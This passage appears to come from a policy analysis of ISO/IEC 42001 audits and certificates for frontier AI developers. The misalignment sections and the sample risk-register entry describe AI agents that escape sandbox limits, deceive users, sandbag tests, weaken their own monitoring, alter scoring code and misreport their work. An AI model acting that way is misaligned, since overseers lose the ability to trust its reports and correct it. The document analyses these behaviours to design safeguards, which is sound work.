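Limits on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, have a similar weakness. They are easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. In the consultation that accompanied the threshold survey, 14 participants warned that such limits can quickly become outdated. The survey's participants also agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a standard set a pass mark on a known test, developers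 would have a reason to train for that test.

Thresholds that developers set themselves can still be enforced. If the example developer wrote the strict criteria into its process controls, releasing the model after a result of 26 points would be a nonconformity, like any other breach of its own rules. An auditor could establish this from the test report and the release date, without having to know whether 5 points was the right limit or do the much harder job of judging the biology.

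Enforcement depends on the developer writing criteria that it could fail to meet. A company might promise to release a model only if the benefits outweigh the risks, but almost any result could satisfy that criterion. An auditor could reasonably object under clause 6.1.1, because a criterion that no realistic result could fail does not help distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Anthropic's demand for a "strong argument" that a model is safe is harder to classify. Nobody can check it by comparing numbers, but a qualified reviewer can judge that an argument is weak.

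The standard requires reasons for including or excluding controls, but no clause expressly requires a company to explain why it set its risk criteria where it did. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI require a clear rationale for each threshold and link it to likelihood and severity. The lax team could then still keep its limit of 20 points rather than adopt 5, but it would have to explain in writing why 20 was safe enough. Outside experts could criticise the explanation if the company published it.

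The example developer could also change its criteria after seeing the results. It might switch from the 2023 baseline to the competing model a week after the 26-point result and still follow every step of its procedure for planned changes. An auditor could object that the two assessments are not comparable, but audits are annual, so the developer's model might already have been on sale for months.

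## Adding misalignment to the list of risk sources

The example developer's thresholds and tests concern what people might do with its new model. The company also has to consider what its internal model, which writes code for its engineers, might do when nobody is misusing it. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists sources of risk to help companies with this, but the list does not include misalignment.

### The sources in Annex C

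Annex C lists seven sources of risk and describes most of them in one sentence each. The table shortens the wording of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

| Source of risk | What the annex describes | Room for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| C.3.1 Complexity of environment | Uncertain performance across a broad range of situations, as in autonomous driving | Some: a model may behave differently in situations nobody tested |
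| C.3.2 Lack of transparency and explainability | Inability to give interested parties appropriate information | Little: opacity hides misalignment but does not cause it |
| C.3.3 Level of automation | Effects on safety, fairness or security | Most: autonomy determines how much a misaligned model can do |
| C.3.4 Machine learning | Poor data or poor collection of data, including data poisoning | Some: training can produce unintended aims, but the annex mentions only data |
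| C.3.5 Hardware | Defective components, or moving models between systems | None |
| C.3.6 Life cycle | Flaws in design, deployment, maintenance or decommissioning | Some: a badly chosen training reward is a design flaw |
| C.3.7 Technology readiness | Unknown factors in immature technology, complacency about mature technology | Little: misalignment could be one of the unknown factors |

Misalignment fits most naturally under "level of automation", because a model that acts without approval can do more damage if its aims are wrong. But the annex's one sentence on automation does not mention a system's aims. A team working from it would probably ask how many steps an agent can take before a person approves one, and might not ask whether the agent would try to avoid the approval.

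The entry on machine learning is about data, and misalignment can arise even if the data are good. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains on the blog thezvi that OpenAI trained one internal model to work on long tasks without giving up, and the model also persisted when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. (The same model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so its persistence probably helped make it useful.) This failure fits better under life-cycle issues, as a design flaw, but that heading is broad enough to cover almost anything.

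ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management guidance that ISO/IEC 42001 refers to, has the same gap. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the American standards body ANSI, lists the same seven headings, and the annex that contains them is also informative. The main text comes a little closer. In CEN-CENELEC's European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), it covers new or emergent risks, advises organisations to consider their internal use of AI, and recommends particular care with individual projects because some AI technologies can be unpredictable.

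Hillsberg's *EXAMPLE: AI risks*, a compliance vendor's list of sample risks, shows how a company might fill in similar headings. Under machine learning, it includes the risk that a system which keeps learning will start to behave in ways that depart from its intended use. But a model that learns nothing after release can still be misaligned, because its training may already have given it the unwanted tendency.

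Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* draws a broader list from both standards and from American and Chinese frameworks. The list includes "lack of full control over the model" among the hazards that can arise from a model and its algorithms. The sources it gives for those hazards include poor explainability, weak security and human errors in the model's architecture, but not misalignment. A company could therefore record loss of control as a hazard without considering misalignment as a possible cause.

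### What an auditor can insist on

Annex C is informative, so it contains no requirements. According to its opening clause, the list of risk sources is not exhaustive, and each organisation should determine which sources are relevant. The example developer can therefore add misalignment to its own list. If it doesn't, an auditor cannot cite Annex C to require the addition.

An auditor could still raise the subject under clause 6.1.2, which requires a company to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. If one of the example developer's objectives is that staff can always stop or correct its models, misalignment plainly threatens it. If the objectives concern only accuracy and customer satisfaction, the auditor has less to work with. Annex C suggests eleven objectives, and none is about keeping control of a system, though safety comes close. (The EU Code, by contrast, names loss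 of control as a risk.)

The company also has a small incentive to leave misalignment out, because doing so avoids some documentation. A note to the definition of the Statement of Applicability requires an organisation to document every risk it identifies and to reflect those risks, along with the controls, in the statement.

### How misalignment differs from error, drift and misuse

A faulty memory chip behaves the same whether or not an engineer is testing it. So does a model with an ordinary error, such as a tendency to misread dates, so more testing gives a better estimate of how often the error occurs. Developers can detect drift, in which performance declines because conditions no longer resemble the training data, by measuring performance regularly. Misuse involves an opponent who adapts, but on an API the developer can filter that person's requests and close the account.

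A misaligned model can interfere with the checks on it. It might behave well in a test and differently afterwards, edit the code that monitors it, or misreport its work. Some of the developer's evidence that the risk is low would then come from the system that poses the risk. Using one model to supervise another does not remove this problem because, as Leone de Castris points out, an AI supervisor has many of the same risk sources as the system it supervises.

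A more capable model usually makes fewer errors, so a company can reasonably expect an upgrade to reduce the risk from errors. An upgrade might also make misalignment rarer, if the new model understands instructions better, but any misalignment that remains is more dangerous because the model can carry out longer plans and is more likely to find a way around a safeguard. The example developer therefore should not copy a low misalignment rating from one model to the next.

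### Recent incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of its agents misbehaving in its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In one, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

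In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI classed two of them as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

An evaluation group's June list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had been more reassuring. It included 25 incidents in which an agent exceeded its brief and used some deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent on the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. The two critical cases at OpenAI suggest that a company may still take months to notice or report an incident.

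These cases show that agents misbehave in ordinary use, but not how often. Turning a count of published incidents into a rate requires knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many incidents went unnoticed. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will also appear worse than one that doesn't.

A developer can calculate a rate from controlled tests because it knows how many tasks it set. But a model may distort those tests too. Barrett and colleagues' list of risks from general-purpose models includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test of dangerous capabilities.

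### An entry for the risk register

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to keep records of its risk assessment process but does not prescribe their form. A common choice is a risk register, a table with an entry for each risk. Suppose the example developer's engineers use the internal model to help write the software that tests the new model for biological-weapons capability. The register could include this entry, with invented figures:

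| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Misalignment: training rewarded the internal model for finishing tasks, and it may treat safeguards as obstacles |
| Event | The model weakens its monitoring, changes how the test software scores answers, and does not report it |
| Consequence | The tests understate what the new model can do, and the company releases it without adequate safeguards |
| Existing controls | Two engineers must approve changes to monitoring or scoring code; a separate system records every session; staff can suspend the model |
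| Evidence | Four confirmed attempts to weaken monitoring in 200,000 sessions last quarter; alignment tests before staff use; incidents at other developers |
| Likelihood | No reliable estimate |
| Owner | Head of internal deployment, who can suspend the model without the research team's consent |
| Trigger for review | A new version, tool or permission; a confirmed attempt to weaken a control; a similar incident elsewhere; otherwise every three months |

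The event is deliberately specific. If the entry read only "the model may be misaligned", nobody would have a reason to require approval for changes to scoring code, and an auditor could not check whether the controls matched the risk.

The risk owner needs authority over the model. CEN-CENELEC's edition of the guidance advises top management to identify individuals with authority to address AI risks. An engineering manager would be a poor choice if suspending the internal model would delay their own work.

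The same guidance recommends tracking failures and lessons across the AI field, which is a good reason to count incidents at other companies as triggers. After OpenAI's October reports, for instance, the example developer should have checked whether its own agents could reach similar data.

Tests used as evidence also have to resemble the way staff use the model. OpenAI concluded from its experience with the long-task model that evaluations should reflect the length of real sessions. A ten-minute test reveals little about an agent that works unattended for a day. OpenAI also found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in use. The example developer could build similar tests from its four confirmed attempts.

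### Where the likelihood field breaks down

The obvious estimate of likelihood is 4 ÷ 200,000, or one attempt to weaken monitoring in every 50,000 sessions. But that includes only the attempts the company detected:

actual attempts = detected attempts ÷ share of attempts that the company detects

If the developer detects 80% of attempts, there were about five, but if it detects only 10%, there were about 40, or one in every 5,000 sessions. The developer could estimate its detection rate by staging harmless attempts and counting how many its systems flag, but real attempts by a model trying to avoid detection may be harder to catch.

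A quarter with no detected attempts would not rule out future ones. As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n trials, its rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 200,000 sessions, that is about one in 67,000. The rule assumes perfect detection and independent trials under constant conditions. Sessions with the same model are not independent, because every copy has the same weights and may react in the same way to a new situation. Conditions also change when the developer replaces the model, because the earlier sessions ran on a different system.

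The register entry also covers more than attempts to change a setting. Its consequence depends on a chain of events, from tampering with the tests to a mistaken release. Organisations usually base likelihood estimates on past incidents, but this chain may never have happened anywhere. Under CEN-CENELEC's guidance, organisations should take into account that historical information about AI can be limited.

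Safeguards must fail independently for the product of their failure rates to give the chance that they all fail. If the engineers who review a change and the monitoring both rely on the model's summary of it, one misleading sentence could defeat both.

The developer might be able to leave the field empty, but clause 6.1.2 still requires it to determine a level of risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks, including badly specified objectives, even if nobody can measure them yet. The developer could do this by assuming that the model will attempt the sabotage, then having a separate team try to get the same changes past the controls. It would rate the risk as high until the controls passed this test. However, managers could not easily compare this rating with one based on probability, such as a rating for a data leak, when deciding which risk to treat first.

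### Whether the omission is a defect

There is a good case that Annex C's omission of misalignment is a defect. A list of risk sources is most useful to people who would not think of them unaided, and Annex C includes defective hardware but not a model that weakens its own monitoring. Frontier developers already know about misalignment, but a smaller company that builds agents on someone else's model may not, and neither may an auditor with a background in information security.

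Defenders of the current text can reply that the general duty to identify risks already covers misalignment, and that naming it would settle its definition too early. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue written to support standards for general-purpose AI, has overlapping categories and leaves readers to choose their own taxonomy. Lists can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act assigns many systems to a risk category based on whether their purpose is on a predefined list. Dhiman reports criticism that the Act misjudges risks and copes poorly with general-purpose AI. Businesses that use ISO/IEC 42001 told the AI Standards Hub, a British standards initiative, that controls need to change as AI risks change.

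The argument about freezing the science is weaker because Annex C isn't binding. If misalignment were added as an eighth heading, companies could still define it in their own way or explain why it was irrelevant, and auditors would have an obvious question to ask. The addition would make less difference to the example developer, whose records already show four confirmed attempts. Given that evidence, an auditor could object under clause 6.1.2 if the risk assessment left out misalignment, even if Annex C didn't list it.

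## Fitting annual audits to the pace of model releases

The example developer reviews the misalignment entry in its risk register at least every three months and releases a flagship model about every four months. Its certification body normally visits once a year. The time between visits matters less if the developer follows a sound process before every release and an auditor can tell afterwards that it did.

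### The audit cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certification bodies, and its 2015 edition is still current (ISO/IEC, 2015). ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems. NABCB, the Indian board that accredits certification bodies, sets out the clauses of both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

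| Step | Timing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 audit | Before certification | Auditors review the system's design and documents, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2 |
| Stage 2 audit | After the company has had time to deal with concerns from stage 1 | Auditors check whether the system works in practice |
| Certification decision | After stage 2 | People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant a three-year certificate |
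| Surveillance audits | At least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision | Auditors check part of the system |
| Recertification audit | Third year, before the certificate expires | Auditors check the whole system again |
| Special audits | Any time | Auditors assess a wider scope, or investigate a complaint or change at short notice |

Stage 1 is mostly preparation. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from another accreditation body, lists as one aim of Stage 1 checking that the company is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews.

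The certification body can also challenge a narrow scope. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to include any particular activity, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. An auditor could use this to question a scope that covers the API but not the training of the model behind it. The clause doesn't explain which processes are significant, so the developer could dispute the auditor's objection.

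In stage 2, auditors must confirm that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. If the developer has made its safety framework part of the management system, this is when an auditor first checks whether the company keeps its commitments under the framework. Before granting the certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan to correct it.

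A surveillance audit must cover internal audits, complaints, changes and continuing operational control, among other things. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, cited the operational control requirement in 2022 when asked whether the first surveillance audit under ISO 9001 could leave out a company's operations. It also treats delaying a surveillance audit into the next calendar year as exceptional.

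Between audits, the company's contract requires it to tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include changes of ownership, key staff, sites and scope, and major changes to the management system, but not new models. The example developer would have to report replacing the executive who approves releases, but it could plausibly decide that it need not report a flagship release under unchanged procedures, even if the model had crossed the biological-weapons threshold.

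### Sampling, audit time and competence

Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records, but they examine only a sample. At the closing meeting they must tell the company that sampling makes their findings uncertain.

Suppose the developer keeps 60 records for a release, three of them are false, and an auditor picks ten at random. The auditor misses the problem if all three false records are among the 50 left unread:

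chance of missing all three = (50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57

So the auditor would miss the problem more than half the time. A good auditor would catch it more often by starting with the most important records, such as the final approval.

The time auditors have depends largely on headcount. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* includes a table of auditor days (one auditor working for one day) that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. An organisation with 126 to 175 people working on AI needs 13 auditor days if it is only an AI producer and 17.5 if it has several roles. With ten people or fewer, the figures are 5 and 6.5. The headcount includes contractors and support staff whose work affects the management system.

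Sensiba's table does not include the number of releases. The certification body must also consider the client's complexity and the risks of its products, so it could allow more time for a frontier developer. If the example developer has 150 people in scope and a surveillance audit takes a third of 17.5 days, the auditors have about six days. Even if they spent all six on releases, they would have two days per model.

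ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits

The audit team must collectively understand machine learning, risk and impact assessment, and all the controls in Annex A. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification market as new. Until the end of 2027, a transitional rule lets team leaders count three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

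These rules should produce auditors who can follow a discussion of how a model works. They don't ensure that anyone on the team can judge a test for biological-weapons capability. The certification body must define the competence needed for each client's technical area, but the examples in ISO/IEC 42006 are fields such as computer vision and applications such as fraud detection. The certification body could bring in a virologist as a technical expert, who may advise the auditors but cannot act as an auditor.

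Auditors may also need material that the developer wants to keep secret. The certification body has to ask in advance which material it will not be allowed to see. If it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access.

### Nine models on one certificate

Suppose a developer receives its certificate in December 2026 and releases a model every February, June and October. Surveillance audits follow in early December 2027 and 2028, and the recertification audit in November 2029. The developer releases three models between audits and nine during the cycle. If the February 2027 release is the new model close to the biological-weapons threshold, customers will have been using it for ten months when the auditors return.

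A developer can release several models between annual audits. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of successive record-holders on a machine learning benchmark, lists four OpenAI models released between April and December 2025.

The models also change a great deal between audits. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. For METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling every 3.6 months. The growth over any period is then:

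growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ 3.6)

Time horizons double 3.33 times a year, so they grow about tenfold between yearly audits. If the trend holds, they will double ten times in three years, reaching 1,024 times their starting length.

Earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 131 days for the period since 2023 and 196 days for the full period.

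| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,024 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | about 330 times |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 4.8 months | 6 times | about 180 times |
| METR, January 2026, full period | 196 days | 4 times | about 50 times |

The yearly figure is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizon of any single model is less certain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often makes it uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

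The thousandfold figure is much more speculative. METR found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work, far longer than the tasks METR has used to measure the trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, already estimated tenfold annual growth but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate does not yet show that slowdown.

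### What the growth shows about risk

A tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean ten times the risk, or even a fixed amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 26 AI systems, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

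Progress on software may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon estimated from METR's data is 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

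The trend is weak evidence about biological weapons because an attacker needs laboratory skills and materials, and a model that can do ten times as much programming might help only slightly more with those.

The trend matters more for cyberattacks and automated AI research, because both depend heavily on software skills. A developer whose model is safely below the thresholds for these risks at one audit could have a model above them well before the next. An auditor who visited OpenAI the winter before Astra reached the company's highest cyber threshold would have seen test results for weaker models.

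### Whether an audited process is enough

Defenders of annual audits can reply that the auditor certifies a process. A helmet maker doesn't need a new ISO 9001 audit for every helmet, and the example developer should not need a new ISO/IEC 42001 audit for every model. If its procedures require dangerous-capability tests, a risk assessment and an approval before each release, the auditor can check that these procedures work. They should then work for February's model as well as October's.

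ISO/IEC 42001 supports this reply because it calls for new risk and impact assessments when there is a significant change, and a new flagship model is one. Schellman advises clients to keep records of both the process and the results, so each model should have its own set. The auditor needs records showing that the assessments were done before the release, rather than in the week before the audit.

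| Record | What the auditor can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of releases, compared with public announcements and server logs | Every release has a file | The company labelled a major change a minor update |
| Test logs with dates and a fingerprint of the weights | The tests ran on the released model, before launch | The testers didn't try hard enough to elicit its abilities |
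| Risk and impact assessments | They predate the launch and discuss the model's new abilities | Staff copied the reasoning from the last model |
| Approval of the remaining risk | The right person approved it, with the results available | The approval was a formality |
| Safeguard tests and fixes | The company closed serious findings before launch | The tests missed an obvious attack |
| Decisions to delay or restrict a release | The process can produce an answer other than yes | No model has yet tested it |

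The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, which changes if the weights do. Without it, a genuine test report might describe an earlier version of the model. The company's AI agents should also have no access to the system that stores the dates, since a misaligned model could alter the evidence.

With only three releases a year, auditors don't need to sample. If the developer skipped its tests for one release, an auditor who checked one at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding out. Checking the dates and approvals for all three would probably take less than a day, which would leave time to examine the riskiest release in depth.

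The reply is therefore stronger than the tenfold figure might suggest. But a company can run its process before every release and still learn less each time, because its tests become too easy for newer models. By January 2026, METR's test suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not perform. A developer whose tests had become that easy would still produce complete records, all dated before launch. The auditor should also ask when the company last changed its tests and how many of the tasks its newest model fails.

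Timing is the other weakness. If the developer skipped February's tests, a nonconformity recorded in December comes ten months late.

### Ways to shorten the gap

| Remedy | When it happens | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-triggered audit | Before or soon after each flagship release | Finds a skipped step early | Cost, and an incentive to avoid the word "release" |
| Change notice with a capability trigger | When a model reaches a threshold | Concentrates attention on the riskiest models | The developer decides whether the threshold has been reached |
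| Continuous evidence | As the developer creates each record | Makes backdating difficult | Someone has to read it |
| Separate safety review | Before a release, or on a fixed schedule | Experts judge the risk itself | Few reviewers, and limits on what they can publish |

Auditing every release would be thorough, but three six-day visits a year instead of one would triple the audit time. The third visit might also add little if nothing in the process had changed. Developers that update models every few weeks would have to decide which updates count as releases, and they would have a reason to count few of them.

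A cheaper option would be a capability trigger. The developer and the certification body could agree in their contract that reaching a capability threshold, or being unable to rule it out, counts as a change the developer must report. The EU Code has its own update triggers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already allows short-notice audits in response to changes, so neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001 would need amending. The developer's tests would still determine when the trigger applied, which is a good reason to include unclear test results.

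Continuous evidence also fits the current rules, because a certification body may request documents between visits. The example developer could send the fingerprint, the test dates and the signed approval on the day of each launch. A reviewer at the certification body could check within an hour that all three were present and in the right order, although this would not show whether the tests were any good.

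A separate safety review can address that question. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. An ordinary ISO audit would not produce findings like these.

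But such reviews are limited by redactions and a shortage of reviewers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure models some time after release or not at all.

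The example developer would do best to combine the last three remedies. It could send the certification body its records at every launch, report any model that might have crossed a threshold, and commission an expert review of that model before releasing it. The yearly audit could then check whether the developer had done all three. A release-triggered audit would be worth the cost mainly when the release process itself had changed.

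### How slowly the standards change

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, and ISO/IEC 42006 followed 19 months later. ISO/IEC (2025) put the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to a vote from February to April 2025, and an earlier version of that text had a 2023 number. The example developer would have released four or five flagship models in those 19 months. It would release 15 between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and that standard's five-year review, due in late 2028, and the committee can then decide to leave the text unchanged.

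METR, by contrast, introduced its time-horizon measurements in March 2025, enlarged the task suite in January 2026 and added much longer tasks in November.

Slow revision does little harm to the rules about process. A requirement to check that a company follows its own procedures stays useful however many models the company releases, and companies would struggle to build a management system around rules that changed every few months. Slow revision is a bigger problem for material that dates quickly, such as Annex B's examples of tests, Annex C's risk sources and the technical fields that guide the choice of auditors.

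Certification bodies can fix the last of these without waiting for ISO, because they set the competence criteria for each client themselves. For its next audit of a frontier developer, a certification body could require auditors with experience of dangerous-capability testing, if it can find them.

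## Reading a frontier developer's certificate

Most of the example developer's customers will see only a badge on its website and, if they ask, a certificate. The certificate means that the auditors found, from the sample of evidence they examined, that an AI management system conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. It does not mean that any model is safe, aligned or below a capability threshold.

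ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 specify what a certificate must contain, and NABCB reproduces both lists. If the example developer certifies only its API, its certificate might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Certification body | Name, address and mark of the issuer, with its accreditation body's symbol |
| Certified client | The example developer, at its headquarters |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
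| Certification scope | AI management system for the provision of the company's model API |
| Statement of Applicability | Version 1.2 |
| Effective date | 7 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 6 December 2029 |
| Notice | This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services |

### Issuing body and accreditation

Private certification bodies inspect companies and award certificates. ISO does neither, as the think tank CEPA points out. Accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies are competent and impartial. The system is still young. Britain's accreditation service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in January 2026.

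If the certificate is accredited, a reader can infer that the certification body did not consult for the developer on AI, security or risk management, or carry out its internal audits, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids both. Accreditation does not imply that the accreditation body has looked at the developer's models. The developer also pays for its own audit, which creates a commercial pressure that the rules require the certification body to manage.

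A logo is easy to copy, so the certificate is worth checking with the issuer. Certification bodies must confirm a certificate's status and scope on request, although a client can ask them to limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Schellman has a public directory of its clients. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* directs readers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates.

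### Certification scope

The scope describes the certified activities, products and services. A reader of the invented certificate can infer that the auditors examined how the company runs its API, but cannot infer anything about the open-weight model, the internal model, or how the company handles its new model before preparing it for sale.

In a certificate's scope statement, "provision" suggests running a service, whereas "development and provision" would include at least some of the work of building the models. The software company ServiceNow limits its scope to the management system supporting its AI products, including "agents, tools, and utilities that leverage internally developed and third-party AI models". That clearly covers products built on models, but it is less clear whether it covers training the internally developed models.

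In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist describe IBM's certification as covering the AI management system for Granite, a family of open-source language models. A frontier developer could also define the scope of its certification around its models.

### Statement of Applicability, dates and exclusions

The version number identifies the list of controls the issuer based the certificate on. If the example developer later publishes version 1.5, a reader can't assume that the auditors have seen it. The number also doesn't show what the list contains, so a reader has to ask for the document to find out whether version 1.2 includes an extra safeguard against biological misuse, for example, or excludes event logs for some models.

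The effective date cannot be earlier than the decision to certify. A reader may infer that the certificate is valid until its expiry date, unless the certification body has suspended or withdrawn it. But if the developer releases its new model in February 2027, its website will show the same certificate beside a model that the auditors may never have examined.

Exclusions are the hardest item to find because neither standard requires the certificate to list them. The certificate omits activities outside the scope, so a reader has to compare the scope with what the company does. The excluded controls are in the Statement of Applicability.

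### What certification does not cover

Some issuers print the limits of certification on the certificate. On the ISO 9001 certificate it issued to Google, EY CertifyPoint (2026) disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of sampling. Schellman warns on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that such audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity". That certificate is 21 pages long, and the last six list the locations in scope, so a reader who sees only the first page could miss a lot. Neither document is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but audits under that standard also rely on samples.

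Under the notice about labelling, the example developer may state that it has a certified management system, but it may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certification body has approved its model. It must also agree not to suggest that the certificate covers activities outside the scope. If it breaks these rules, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or take legal action.

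Product certification is separate from ISO/IEC 42001 certification. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Before a frontier model could be certified this way, people would have to agree on the requirements it must meet.

Suppose the example developer releases its new model under the lax criteria one of its teams proposed, and outside researchers then show that the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. The certificate could still be accurate, because those criteria can satisfy the standard.

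The certification body does not guarantee the model either. ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. According to a note, this covers damage caused by a breach of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

### Microsoft, AWS and Google

Microsoft says its certificates cover Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives customers access to AI models on Microsoft's cloud. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* adds Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The certification body Mastermind issued the certificates under IAS accreditation. Customers can get the certificates and the audit reports from a Microsoft portal, and the reports should be much more informative.

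The Foundry certification includes OpenAI models that Microsoft offers. A customer can infer that auditors examined how Microsoft manages that service, but not that they examined how OpenAI trained the models. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of these models depends on how at least three organisations manage AI: OpenAI, Microsoft and the bank itself. Microsoft says that customers who want their own certificate must have an assessor evaluate their organisation and how they use the product.

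The certification that Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in November 2024 covered four services, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Amazon Bedrock provides access to general-purpose models, and Amazon Q Business is a workplace assistant. The other two are narrower tools. Textract extracts text from documents, and Transcribe turns speech into text. The surveillance audit in November 2025 produced no findings, which is mildly reassuring about the part of the system the auditors checked, but they could have missed problems elsewhere.

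AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* identifies the issuer as Schellman, which the American accreditation body ANAB accredits. It refers readers to the certificate for the list of services in scope, which is sensible because the list may have changed since 2024.

Google has the broadest product list of the three, with Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so two certified companies may have different safeguards. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced the certification in December 2024. Despite the title, an auditor can certify only the management system that is supposed to carry out the commitment.

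Other wording is similarly loose. Google describes its products as certified, and Microsoft says in its announcement that the products "are validated by an independent third party". In both cases, the certification body certified the management system for the products. A customer who takes these phrases literally could think that somebody had tested the Gemini app or an OpenAI model and passed it.

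### Anthropic

On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had certified the company's AI management system under ANAB accreditation. The announcement does not give the scope of the certification, but refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate.

Anthropic's other public descriptions don't settle the certificate's scope either. Its help article on its certifications is about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends users of consumer products to a different page. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't state a scope. Its date, 21 October 2025, is when the entry was created or renewed, not the date of the certificate. None of this shows that the certificate covers only commercial products, or that it covers Anthropic's research.

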